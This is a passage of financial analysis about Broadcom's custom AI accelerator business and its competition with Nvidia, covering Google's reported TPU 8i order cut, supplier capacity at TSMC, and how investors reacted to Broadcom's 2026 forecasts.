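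Shan and colleagues' estimate comes closest to such a comparison, and it puts Jalapeño about level with Vera Rubin. Tan's "half the cost" may describe the price of some chips. Jalapeño may also reach half the cost per token once OpenAI adds speculative decoding, but it has not yet done so on the published figures.

### Why specialized chips can win, and what they give up

Tan says a chip designed around a customer's own language models "will outperform any GPU". OpenAI's results suggest a somewhat different reason for custom chips' performance. Jalapeño did well on DeepSeek R1 and Kimi, which other companies developed and which were not in OpenAI's original production plan for the chip. Shan and colleagues call it a general inference chip and say OpenAI did not build it just for its own models.

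OpenAI designed its chip for inference, not training. A GPU has to be good at both, and it has to run programs that customers wrote years ago. OpenAI could leave out hardware that inference doesn't need and had no old software to support, so it was free to arrange the cores and memory to reduce waiting.

More specialized chips carry more risk if models change. Google's TPUs multiply numbers on large grids of arithmetic units, which work best when a model's dimensions fit the grid. For example, a grid 256 units wide needs two passes for 300 columns and uses 59 percent of its capacity. Jalapeño supports smaller shapes, so it should run unusual models more efficiently. But OpenAI began the project in mid-2024 and will receive most of the chips in late 2027, and models could change a lot in that time.

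Software used to be one of the best reasons to stay with Nvidia. Most AI developers know its programming system, CUDA. But on Jalapeño, OpenAI needs new kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's calculations, for each new family of models. OpenAI used Codex to get the three public models running well within two months. For some parts of GPT-OSS, the AI-written kernels were 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those by human experts. If AI can do this reliably, any company with a new chip can catch up with CUDA much faster.

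Custom chips are harder to resell than Nvidia's GPUs because they have fewer potential buyers, which makes them more expensive to finance without a guarantee like Broadcom's. Nvidia describes its machines as interchangeable, durable and easy to redeploy, according to cnyes, and it has many customers who could use them secondhand.

### Nvidia's replies

At the end of January, reporters in Taipei asked Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, whether custom chips would overtake GPUs. He dismissed the idea, saying, "It doesn't make sense" (Gairola, 2026, *Jensen Huang Has No Fear Of Custom Chips From Tech Giants*).

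At the Computex trade show, Huang argued that choosing the wrong design because its chips are cheaper is a false economy. When power is scarce, he said, "throughput per watt is revenue". That is a good argument against cheap, inefficient chips, but Jalapeño leads on throughput per watt in the figures published so far.

OpenAI published its results the day before Nvidia's August earnings call. Huang replied on the call that Nvidia builds a complete "AI factory platform" rather than a single-purpose chip, according to 0dev's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Responds to OpenAI's Custom 'Jalapeño' AI Chip*. This is a stronger reply because it doesn't depend on Nvidia winning every benchmark. A company that needs to train models, run them and rent out spare capacity can do all three with GPUs.

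Huang resigned in November, and Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive. Nvidia reported on its call that month that large data center operators had put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. The quick rollout supports Kerravala's argument that Nvidia's real advantage has always been its systems, software and supply chain, not its chips. OpenAI, by contrast, still has to learn how to run Jalapeño at scale.

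### How much larger Nvidia is

Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, up $18.6 billion from the previous quarter. Broadcom's guidance for AI revenue in nearly the same three months is $21.7 billion, about a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue.

Comparing revenue exaggerates the difference in computing capacity, because Nvidia charges more per gigawatt. In August, Nvidia expected Vera Rubin to make up about 20 percent of data center revenue in the quarter. If it did, and Grace Blackwell made up the rest, Nvidia's sales were enough for roughly 4 gigawatts. Broadcom's $21.7 billion would equip 1.9 gigawatts at $11.5 billion per gigawatt, or 1.1 gigawatts at $20 billion. By this rough measure of capacity, Nvidia is two to four times as large as Broadcom, compared with five times by revenue.

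Nvidia is also more profitable. Its operating margin was 67 percent, while that of Broadcom's semiconductor segment was 61 percent in the quarter to August 2. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that Nvidia now counts employees' pay in shares as a cost in its adjusted figures. Broadcom does not, so the true gap is wider.

Broadcom is growing faster than Nvidia, but from a much lower base. Its guidance implies that AI revenue more than tripled over the year, while Nvidia's data center revenue rose 110 percent. Nvidia has raised its growth forecast for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70 to 75 percent, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). That would take its total revenue from about $420 billion to about $740 billion, an increase nearly three times the AI revenue Broadcom expects in fiscal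 2027.

Both companies can meet their forecasts because Nvidia can't fill all its orders. Nvidia said in August that demand was high enough for about 100 percent growth and that the shortage could last until the end of its fiscal 2028. A company that can't get enough GPUs has a reason to buy XPUs even if they are no better. The shortage helps Broadcom in 2027, but it also means strong XPU sales don't prove Tan's performance claims.

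### Broadcom's customers still buy GPUs

Large data center operators, several of which have their own chips, still spent $48.7 billion on Nvidia's data center products between May and July, 102 percent more than a year earlier, according to S&P Global (2026). Nvidia's other data center customers spent $40.3 billion. Few of them could afford to develop an XPU, so Broadcom has little chance of selling them one, though it can sell them switches.

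Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle all have Vera Rubin racks running, according to Blackwood. Many cloud customers have software written for Nvidia's chips, and Google would lose their business if it offered only TPUs, so having the racks doesn't mean Google prefers GPUs for its own models.

OpenAI needs GPUs for training and plans to keep using them for inference. Zuhair reports in *OpenAI Is Set to Be the Biggest Customer for the Upcoming NVIDIA-Groq* that OpenAI's agreement with Nvidia includes 3 gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity, more than twice the 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño planned for 2027. In March, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted Nvidia's new inference chip for Codex, one of the products Jalapeño is meant to run. OpenAI's hardware chief, Richard Ho, told Axios that AMD is also part of the company's computing plans.

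Anthropic probably uses GPUs through Microsoft, to which it has committed at least $44.9 billion. Anthropic is also looking into designing its own chips, according to Axios. Broadcom could win that work, as it did with OpenAI, but Anthropic would then have an alternative to the TPUs that Broadcom expects to sell it in large numbers.

Nvidia can also compete with Broadcom on financing. It has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs and is working with Apollo, Blackstone and four other firms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors, according to cnyes. Apollo and Blackstone also helped Broadcom set up the AI XPV platform.

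## Outside reports on orders, suppliers and construction

The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported on November 20, 2026, that Google had cut its planned 2027 shipments of the TPU 8i by about 1 million chips. Broadcom's shares fell that day. The report weakens the case for Google as a large source of Broadcom's growth. Broadcom could still reach its $115 billion forecast if other customers take the capacity Google gave up.

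### Kuo's survey

Kuo works for TF International Securities and is best known for predicting Apple's products from its suppliers' plans. 新浪网's *郭明錤：谷歌已削减了2027年博通设计的TPU 8i系列出货量约100万台* (2026) gives his findings almost in full. He reports that Google has cut 2027 shipments of the Broadcom-designed TPU 8i series by about one million units, or about 20 percent. The cut falls mainly on the 8i Max, the more expensive version. Google also plans to take more of MediaTek's 8t, though it has not settled the details.

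The Chinese word for "units" in that article can also mean machines. 东方财富网's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重* (2026) uses the counting word for chips in describing the same survey, so Kuo almost certainly means accelerators rather than racks. Neither article includes a response from Google or Broadcom.

If 1 million chips are 20 percent of the series, the whole series is about 5 million chips. Kuo did not say whether that is the total before or after the cut. Google's plan may have fallen from 5 million to 4 million, or from 6 million to 5 million, a 17 percent cut. He also rounded both figures, so the total could easily be half a million higher or lower.

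The cut probably reduces revenue by a larger percentage than it reduces the number of chips. For example, if the 8i Max sells for twice as much as the ordinary 8i, and Google had planned to take 2 million of the Max and 3 million of the ordinary version, dropping 1 million Max chips would remove 20 percent of the chips but 29 percent of the revenue. Google and Broadcom have not published either price, so outsiders cannot reliably estimate the loss in dollars. Each $1,000 of the Max's actual price would add $1 billion to Broadcom's lost revenue.

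Some of that revenue may fall outside fiscal 2027 anyway, because Kuo presumably means the calendar year. Broadcom would count any chips that Google had planned to receive in November or December 2027 towards fiscal 2028.

Kuo's explanation is that Google lacks the components and electricity to do everything it wants. Google has said repeatedly in recent months that developing its most advanced models comes first. When power is limited, that priority favors the 8t, its training chip. If Kuo is right, Google still has uses for the chips it gave up.

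Cost could be another reason. Counterpoint Research pointed out in April that Google avoids Broadcom's markup when it works with MediaTek. If cost drove the change, that would worry Broadcom more, because Google would still want a cheaper supplier after the shortage ended.

### Whether the total includes Anthropic's chips

Kuo describes the shipments as Google's, but Anthropic uses the same chip. Tan expects Anthropic to deploy 5 gigawatts of the ordinary 8i in 2027.

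If the 8i uses about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, as Jalapeño does, 5 gigawatts would require 4 million chips. That is most of Kuo's total if his 5 million figure already reflects the cut, and all of what remains if it doesn't. Google would get at most 1 million, even though Broadcom planned to ship it the 8i "in high volume" from August 2026.

Kuo may instead have left out Anthropic's chips. In that case, Broadcom would make 8 or 9 million 8i chips in 2027, in addition to MediaTek's 8t chips. FundaAI, a research firm that tracks AI suppliers, projected 2.5 million MediaTek chips for 2027 based on the packaging capacity it could see, and reported that Google and MediaTek were aiming for enough capacity to make 4 to 5 million. The total would be between 10.5 million and 14 million TPUs.

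Published estimates of all TPU production in 2027 are mostly lower. TrendForce relayed an early figure of 5 million from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times. In August, Duprey (2026) reported a newer forecast of 8.8 million in *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027*. Wccftech's *Google Taps MediaTek to Build TPUv9 “Triggerfish”* gives 10 to 11 million, based on FundaAI's research.

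These estimates fit together better if Kuo's 5 million includes Anthropic's chips. But then there are hardly enough chips for Anthropic's 5 gigawatts and Google's own needs, unless the 8i uses much less power than Jalapeño. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic will receive fewer than 5 gigawatts of 8i chips during calendar 2027. Broadcom's component orders also support this explanation.

Even if the total includes Anthropic's chips, the cut should mostly affect Google's own purchases, because Tan's plan for Anthropic uses the ordinary 8i, not the Max.

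### What suppliers can know

Kuo did not name his sources. In an earlier post about another Google chip, *Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)*, he attributed his information to "industry checks", which usually means talking to the companies that make, package and test a product.

Such companies often learn of a change before investors do, because they have to reserve machines and materials months ahead. A firm that tests the 8i Max would quickly notice if Google cut its plan for 2027. It would not normally know what Google pays Broadcom or whether Google has to pay for a minimum quantity even if it orders less, and it might not know which company will use the chips.

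Suppliers can also misread the reason for a smaller order. Broadcom expects to start making its own substrates in fiscal 2027, and an outside substrate maker could mistake the lost business for weaker demand for the chip. That doesn't explain Kuo's finding very well, since he reports that Google plans more of the 8t at the same time.

Any two published estimates of total TPU production differ by more than 1 million chips, the size of the cut. That is a good reason to distrust the 5 million total, but a weaker reason to distrust the cut, because an analyst who asks the same suppliers every few months can notice that a plan has shrunk even if his estimate of its size is wrong.

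### Whether the cut contradicts the forecast

The cut would lower Broadcom's fiscal 2027 revenue only if Tan counted those chips in the $115 billion and Broadcom could not sell the capacity to someone else. Kuo did not say when Google decided on the cut. Broadcom may have known before September 2, or Google's original plan may have been larger than the amount Tan included.

Broadcom should be able to find other buyers, because Tan said demand exceeded the outlook. Broadcom could use the wafers for Anthropic's ordinary 8i chips if TSMC had not started processing them. OpenAI's Jalapeño also uses a 3-nanometer process, but it needs a newer kind of HBM than the 8i, so Broadcom could not simply reuse the 8i's memory. Google may also want TSMC to give some of the capacity to MediaTek for the 8t.

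Any replacement customer would need buildings with electricity, and Anthropic would also need more outside financing. If Anthropic took Google's place, Broadcom might report the same revenue but would depend more on a customer whose debts it has already guaranteed.

If Kuo's survey is right, Broadcom could therefore still reach $115 billion, though probably with a different mix of customers. Broadcom would also be less likely to beat the forecast by much, since an unexpectedly large Google order was one of the more believable ways to do so.

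Outside estimates suggest that Google's demand will keep growing in fiscal 2028. Tom's Hardware reported that the brokerage Fubon expects Google to have 12 to 15 million TPUs made that year, roughly as many as the 12.4 million GPUs Fubon expects from Nvidia. The new TPUs would each contain four compute dies, so Google's use of factory capacity would more than double.

Counterpoint expects MediaTek to ship nearly 5 million custom AI chips in 2028. If all of them were TPUs, about 7 to 10 million TPUs would remain for Broadcom and any other supplier, compared with the 4 or 5 million left in Kuo's 2027 total. Broadcom can therefore sell Google many more chips even if it loses market share.

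### Google's deal with Marvell

Google also signed up another supplier before Broadcom gave its forecast. On July 29, it agreed with Marvell, a smaller American rival of Broadcom, to develop several kinds of custom chips to work with TPUs. According to Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026), these include AI inference accelerators, network and storage controllers, and chips that do some computing close to the memory.

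Marvell gave Google a warrant, the right to buy up to 59 million Marvell shares later at $206.58 each. BNN Bloomberg (2026) valued the stake at $12.18 billion. Google earns a small part of the warrant over the first year and the rest in 240 equal steps, one for every $500 million it spends on the custom chips.

The warrant works like a discount that grows with Marvell's share price. Each $500 million Google spends gives it the right to buy about 240,000 shares at a fixed price. If the shares trade $100 above that price, the right is worth $24 million, or nearly 5 percent of what Google spent.

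To earn the whole warrant, Google would have to spend $120 billion by the end of Marvell's fiscal 2033, an average of about $18.5 billion a year. The purchases are "discretionary", according to the filing, so Google has not committed to making them.

The deal matters more for later years than for fiscal 2027. OpenAI started the Jalapeño project in mid-2024 and will receive most of the chips in late 2027, and Marvell's inference accelerator could take about as long. But purchases since August 2026 count towards the warrant, so Marvell may supply some of the simpler chips soon.

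An inference accelerator for Google is similar to the 8i, which Broadcom sells to Google. According to TrendForce, the Morningstar analyst William Kerwin was still not very worried for Broadcom. He took the agreement mainly as evidence that demand for TPUs is rising, though he thought Google was adding suppliers faster than expected. TrendForce also mentions AMD as a possible participant in the tenth generation of TPUs.

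MediaTek is the nearer competitor. In late July it raised its target share of the 2027 custom AI chip market from 10–15 percent to 15–20 percent. Wccftech reports that MediaTek will start making two more TPUs in the second half of 2027. Both chips would reach large volumes in 2028, when Broadcom expects its own AI revenue to double.

FundaAI reports that MediaTek's first TPU lost several months in 2025 after a failed tape-out. This gives some outside support to Tan's claim that the 8i overtook a chip Google had started earlier. The delay is also a reason Google might want to keep Broadcom for its most urgent orders, even at a higher price.

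### Advanced wafers and packaging

TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said on October 15 that demand still far exceeded supply (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). He could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded.

Tan's statement that Broadcom has secured its supply for 2027 and 2028 could still be true, because a customer that reserved capacity early can receive everything it ordered while others face shortages. But Wei's remarks cast doubt on Tan's suggestion in June that Broadcom could get much more at short notice.

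The 8i and Jalapeño both depend on TSMC's 3-nanometer factories. According to Wallstreetcn's account of the October call, TSMC has brought forward production at its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027 and plans to open another 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2028.

Processing and packaging chips takes months, so neither factory can add much to the revenue Broadcom records by October 31, 2027. The Arizona factory could help for most of fiscal 2028, and the Tainan factory could help only towards the end of that year. Some existing 3-nanometer capacity may become available sooner as phone makers move to TSMC's 2-nanometer process, whose output Wei expects to double in 2027.

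TSMC's accounts show roughly $15 billion in revenue from 3-nanometer wafers in the quarter to September, a rate of about $60 billion a year. Broadcom's $115 billion of AI chips would cost around $46 billion to make. If a third of that went on 3-nanometer wafers, Broadcom would need about a quarter of TSMC's current 3-nanometer output. That share is plausible for one of TSMC's biggest customers, but Nvidia needs the same process for Vera Rubin.

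Packaging is the other stage where TSMC can hold up deliveries. Its CoWoS process mounts the processor and HBM side by side on a layer of silicon that connects them. TrendForce (2025) reported that TSMC planned to reach 120,000 to 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from at most 80,000 a month at the end of 2025. Nvidia had reserved more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, and MediaTek was expected to seek over 150,000 wafers for 2027.

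At 125,000 wafers a month, TSMC could package 1.5 million a year. If Nvidia kept half and MediaTek got its 150,000, about 600,000 would remain for Broadcom, AMD and everyone else. Assuming 16 finished chips per wafer, 5 million 8i chips would need about 310,000 wafers. So Kuo's total fits within TSMC's planned capacity, with some room for Jalapeño and Meta's chips. A total of 9 million would need 560,000 wafers and leave almost nothing for anyone else, which is another reason to think Kuo included Anthropic.

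Intel could relieve some of the pressure. Google plans to use Intel's EMIB-T packaging for one of MediaTek's next TPUs, Humufish. In his earlier post, Kuo put the yield, the share of packages that work, at 90 percent in Intel's technology tests, compared with more than 98 percent for an established method. He thought going from 90 to 98 percent would be harder than reaching 90. If Intel struggles, Google may need more of Broadcom's chips in 2028, or MediaTek may have to compete with Broadcom for more of TSMC's packaging.

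TSMC doesn't make HBM or package substrates, so its expansion can't show whether Broadcom has enough of either. In his explanation, Kuo refers to a tight supply chain but doesn't say which part is scarce.

### Electricity and buildings

Kuo's mention of data center power limits gives some independent support to Tan's view that how much customers can install will depend on sites as well as chips. Google can pay for its own data centers, so if it still has to choose between the 8t and the 8i, money alone does not solve the problem.

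If the million chips that Google cut each used 1.25 kilowatts, as Jalapeño does, they would have needed at least 1.25 gigawatts before cooling. The faster 8i Max may well use more. Google could use that electricity to run a large number of 8t chips, so giving up the 8i doesn't necessarily mean that any of its buildings will be late.

This is only weak evidence about construction. Kuo does not identify a delayed building or a missing grid connection, and Google's shortage cannot show whether the sites for Anthropic and OpenAI will be ready. Chip suppliers are also poorly placed to judge, because a packaging company can see that a customer has ordered fewer parts but has no particular way of knowing when a utility will connect a site.

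Building permits, grid connection dates and developers' progress reports for the sites would be better evidence. For fiscal 2027, Anthropic's sites matter most because Tan expects Anthropic to be the largest XPU customer.

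## How investors reacted

Broadcom's shares fell 2.5 percent after the September results, from $367.24 at the close on September 2, just before the release, to $357.89 two days later. They lost much more in November, and by November 30 they were at $327.08, 11 percent below the September 2 close.

| Time (New York) | Price | Change from September 2 close |
|---|---|---|
| September 2, close | $367.24 | |
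| September 2, 7:59 p.m. | $364.23 | −0.8% |
| September 3, soon after the open | about $346 | −5.9% |
| September 4, close | $357.89 | −2.5% |
| September 8, early afternoon | $368.56 | +0.4% |
| September 30, close | $351.19 | −4.4% |
| November 20, open | $342.90 | −6.6% |
| November 20, 12:20 p.m. | $306.97 | −16.4% |
| November 30, close | $327.08 | −10.9% |

### The first week

Broadcom published its results at 4:15 p.m., 15 minutes after the stock market closed. Some trading continues in the evening, but there are so few buyers and sellers that small orders can move the price sharply. The shares first fell about 3 percent, according to INDmoney, then rose to about 2 percent above the close when Tan gave his forecasts for 2027 and 2028 on the call. By the end of the evening they were slightly below the close. Reports of the late fall range from just over 1 percent, in a Reuters report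 carried by The Standard, to almost 2 percent, in SiliconANGLE, probably because the outlets checked the price at different times.

The reaction worsened the next morning, when the shares were down 5.9 percent minutes after the market opened, their largest fall since August 14, according to 每日经济新闻's *博通股价下跌5.9%，创8月14日以来最大跌幅* (2026). Other chip and storage companies were also falling. The main index of American-listed chip shares had lost 2 percent, according to Tiger Newspress' *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Falls 2%; Western Digital, Broadcom down over 5%*, so perhaps a third of Broadcom's early fall had little to do with its results.

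Technology shares then recovered as bond yields eased, and the Nasdaq composite index closed 1.4 percent higher, according to WPLG's *Tech stocks lead a rally on Wall Street as bond yields ease* (2026). Broadcom regained part of its loss by the end of the week. On September 8, the first trading day after a long weekend, its shares were back above their pre-results price, according to Wallace's *Broadcom (NASDAQ:AVGO) Shares Up 3%* (2026).

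Before the report, options prices implied that Broadcom's shares would move about 7 percent in either direction by the end of that week. The actual move was about a third of that.

### Whether Broadcom missed expectations

Broadcom's third-quarter revenue beat every published consensus estimate. Its fourth-quarter guidance fell short of some but not others, because the data firms that publish these averages don't all include the same analysts.

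| | Consensus, $ billion | Broadcom, $ billion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue, FactSet | 29.2 | 29.59 | +1.3% |
| Third-quarter revenue, LSEG | 29.36 | 29.59 | +0.8% |
| Third-quarter revenue, INDmoney | 29.49 | 29.59 | +0.3% |
| Fourth-quarter guidance, FactSet | 34.68 | 34.8 | +0.3% |
| Fourth-quarter guidance, LSEG | 35.03 | 34.8 | −0.7% |

Even the shortfall against LSEG's average may not mean much. Analysts were predicting the revenue Broadcom would eventually report, which is usually a little higher than its guidance. Broadcom beat its third-quarter revenue guidance by 0.65 percent. If it did the same in the fourth quarter, revenue would be $35.03 billion, exactly LSEG's average.

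Investors had slightly better reasons to be disappointed with the details. Broadcom forecast an operating margin of 66 percent, while analysts had expected about 66.5 percent. On $34.8 billion of revenue, that half point amounts to $174 million of profit, or about 3 cents a share after tax. Software revenue of $8.75 billion was below both the consensus of $8.82 billion and Broadcom's own forecast of roughly $8.9 billion. Growth in annual recurring software revenue slowed from 17 to 15 percent.

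### Why a record quarter can lower the price

A share gives its owner a claim on future profits, so its price already reflects the profits investors expect. Suppose they value Broadcom at 12 times the earnings they expect for fiscal 2028. If a report makes them lower that expectation from $32 to $31 a share, the price should fall from $384 to $372, even if the company has just announced a record profit.

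The June report is a more extreme case.

| | June report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue against consensus | 0.4% below | 0.8% above |
| Adjusted earnings per share against consensus | $2.44 against $2.40 | $3.32 against $3.24 |
| Next quarter's revenue guidance against consensus | 3% above | 0.7% below to 0.3% above |
| AI revenue forecast for fiscal 2027 | unchanged at more than $100 billion | raised to about $115 billion |
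| Share price beforehand | up more than 40% | 24% below its June high |
| Share price afterwards | down 12.6% in one day | down 2.5% in two days |

The revenue Broadcom reported in June was below analysts' consensus for the first time since December 2024, but only by $80 million. According to SiliconANGLE, the shares fell a little on that news and much further once Tan declined to raise the AI forecast. A general market decline did not cause the fall, since the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, rose 0.4 percent that day (Axios, 2026). Other AI chip shares also fell, which Axios attributed to Broadcom's outlook. Semafor also pointed to the long rally in chip shares beforehand, after which one strategist thought they were "due for a rest".

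The share price before each report and the longer-term forecast explain why the shares did better in September than in June better than next-quarter guidance does, since guidance alone would have suggested the opposite. Barchart argued in June that the share price already reflected so much good news that only a higher forecast or a real surprise could have lifted it.

By September, Broadcom's share price reflected much lower expectations. The shares had dropped about 20 percent from their record by mid-July, partly because investors feared that MediaTek would take TPU orders from Broadcom, according to TechNews' *博通從史高摔 2 成 大摩：聯發科搶食 TPU 疑慮過頭* (2026). They fell another 3.9 percent on August 19 after Google and Marvell announced their chip agreement, according to StockStory's *Why Broadcom (AVGO) Stock Is Trading Lower Today* (2026). With these worries already priced in, a slightly disappointing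 forecast for one quarter could do less damage to the shares.

The $115 billion forecast could still disappoint some analysts, who had $200 billion in mind based on Tan's gigawatt figures. For them, a more precise figure close to the old minimum was not obviously good news, which may be why the stock's rise during the call did not last.

### What the analysts argued

Patrick Moorhead of the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy was among the most positive about the longer-term outlook. On September 2 he called the gigawatts Tan had listed for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta "committed capacity, not aspiration", and said they closed most of the gap to what investors wanted. "Committed" overstates it, because only part of OpenAI's and Meta's capacity is known to be under contract or on order.

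Banks and brokers also raised their price targets, the prices they expect a share to reach, usually within a year. On September 3, BMO Capital Markets raised its target from $455 to $575 (Griffin, 2026, *BMO Capital Markets Raises Broadcom (NASDAQ:AVGO) Price Target to $575.00*), and Rosenblatt Securities raised its target from $500 to $600 (Edgeman, 2026, *Broadcom (NASDAQ:AVGO) Given New $600.00 Price Target at Rosenblatt Securities*). Jefferies, Goldman Sachs and Bernstein also stayed positive, according to *Broadcom Aktie* (2026), a German market report.

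INDmoney agreed with Tan about gross margin, with one reservation. It calculated that gross profit would rise about 14.5 percent in the fourth quarter, to $25.4 billion, even though the margin was due to fall from 75 to 73 percent. Revenue was due to rise faster, by 17.6 percent. INDmoney cautioned that software, which has supported the margin so far, will support it less if software revenue stays flat while AI revenue grows.

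Investors also worried about customer financing because Broadcom has set no overall limit on its guarantees. INDmoney compared the $29 billion maximum on the first deal with Broadcom's $24 billion of cash and considered it too large to treat as a minor detail. The October deal strengthened that objection by raising the maximum to three times the cash Broadcom held in August.

Broadcom is also becoming more dependent on a few buyers. Its five largest end customers provided about 45 percent of revenue in the first half of fiscal 2026, up from 40 percent a year earlier. Morgan Stanley argued in July that investors were too worried about MediaTek and that Broadcom remained a main beneficiary of AI spending. INDmoney argued in September that Google wants several suppliers and that Broadcom can grow while losing some of its share. That view is reasonable as long as Google's total spending on TPUs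 keeps rising quickly.

Few analysts were openly negative. Macquarie lowered its rating to neutral in June, but StockStory (2026) described the usual view after the shares fell as a "catalyst gap", meaning that the shares lacked a new reason to rise, not that demand for AI had collapsed. Hupp (2026) reported that 30 of 34 firms rated the shares a buy on September 9 and four a hold. Their average target was $501.77, 36 percent above the previous day's share price. These ratings are little help in judging how likely Broadcom is to reach its $115 billion forecast, because nearly every analyst has the same rating and most kept it while the shares lost a quarter of their value.

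### From September to the end of November

The shares drifted lower in September. On October 1 they traded at $343.64, down 2.1 percent that day (Griffin, 2026, *Broadcom (NASDAQ:AVGO) Shares Down 2.1%*). They opened at almost the same price on November 20.

On November 16 the shares fell for a second straight trading day, after the investment bank Rothschild lowered its rating on the stock. International Business Times' *Broadcom Drops for Second Day* (2026) linked the fall to the downgrade, turmoil in Nvidia's leadership, and wider doubts about whether spending on AI infrastructure could last. It is not known how much each factor contributed, though the last two affected the whole industry.

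The shares fell much further on November 20, the day Kuo reported that Google had cut its order for the TPU 8i. By 12:20 p.m. they were 10.5 percent below their opening price, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom (AVGO) Drops 10.5% Intraday, Dragging Key Partners Lower* (2026), and press reports put the full-day fall at about 12 percent.

Kuo's report probably explains part of the fall, but the chips he described can't account for all of it. Broadcom has about 4.9 billion shares, so the fall between the open and 12:20 p.m. reduced its market value by roughly $175 billion. Even if the million missing chips would have sold for $30,000 each at a 60 percent gross margin, Broadcom would lose $18 billion of gross profit. To justify the rest of the fall, investors would have to expect Google to buy less for years, or have become more pessimistic about AI spending in general.

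Falls in other stocks that day suggest general pessimism. Astera Labs, which makes chips that connect AI processors, fell 9.7 percent. Arista Networks, which buys Broadcom's switch chips, fell 9.6 percent, and the server maker Dell fell 8.8 percent. A smaller Google order for one Broadcom chip should hardly affect Dell. However, 24/7 Wall St. chose these companies because of their connections with Broadcom, so they aren't a fair sample of the sector. Some investors may also have sold them because Broadcom was falling.

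*Broadcom nach Google-Schreck* (2026), a German commentary published on November 26, argued that the market had overreacted. It referred to reports that Google might develop more of its chips internally. If Google did, Broadcom would lose more than it would from one smaller order, because it could also lose work on later TPU generations.

On November 30, Morgan Stanley named Broadcom its top chip stock, and the shares rose 2.3 percent to $327.08. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results* (2026) links to a report from the same day that the Philadelphia chip index rose 4.69 percent. The recommendation may have helped Broadcom, but if the two moves cover the same period, its shares rose less than the index.

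Goldman Sachs had cut its price target from $540 to $460 and UBS from $470 to $425, but both still rated the shares a buy. The new targets were 41 and 30 percent above the November 30 price. On September 2 the shares had been up about 6 percent for the year, half the gain of the S&P 500, but by the end of November they were down about 6 percent.

### What the price shows about the forecast

At $327.08, the shares cost about 28 times the roughly $11.60 Broadcom should earn per share in fiscal 2026, but only 11 times the $30 that Tan has promised for fiscal 2028. Investors would normally pay more than 11 times 2028 earnings for a company whose profits they expected to keep growing after that year, so the price suggests that they doubt either the target or the growth after it.

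The share price could mean either that investors expect Broadcom to miss its forecast by a wide margin or that they expect it to meet the forecast and then stop growing. As a rough calculation, suppose investors want a 12 percent annual return and expect the shares to trade at 20 times earnings in two years. A price of $327 today would then imply earnings of about $20.50 per share in fiscal 2028, a third below Tan's $30 target. If investors instead fully believe the target, the same price implies that they expect the shares to trade at only 13.7 times earnings, perhaps because they think AI spending will fall after 2028.

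Interest rates also make the fall in the share price harder to interpret, because they affect the return investors require. If investors expect a share to be worth $600 in two years, they will pay $496 today for a return of 10 percent a year, but only $478 for a return of 12 percent. That 3.5 percent difference is larger than Broadcom's fall in the two days after its results, and it can arise without anyone changing their view of the company.

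Share prices are better evidence of which news investors consider important than of whether that news is right. Investors reacted much more strongly to the unchanged AI forecast in June than to the third-quarter figures in September, and they also reacted very strongly on the day of Kuo's report. But they could not know whether Kuo was right, because most of them have no more access to Google's orders, Anthropic's building sites or TSMC's schedules than anyone else.

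### Before the December results

Broadcom will publish its fourth-quarter results after the market closes on December 9 and hold its call at 5 p.m. New York time. The main benchmark is its own guidance of $34.8 billion in revenue and a 66 percent operating margin. Broadcom usually beats its revenue guidance slightly, so a result of about $35 billion would not be very surprising. A margin below 66 percent would be more informative because it would suggest that the new accelerators earn less than management expected in September.

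Guidance for November to January, the first quarter of fiscal 2027, may matter more to investors than the results. If AI revenue grew steadily to total $115 billion for the year, it would be about $24 billion in that quarter. Broadcom could still meet the forecast after a lower figure, since Tan expects more shipments later in the year, but investors would have to wait longer to see whether he was right.

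Tan might also leave the $115 billion forecast unchanged, as he did with the earlier forecast in June. But Broadcom has since said that it won't update the outlook every quarter, and the shares are 32 percent below their June high. In June, they had just risen by more than 40 percent. A large move on December 10 would not be unusual, since StockStory counted 19 moves of more than 5 percent in the year to August.
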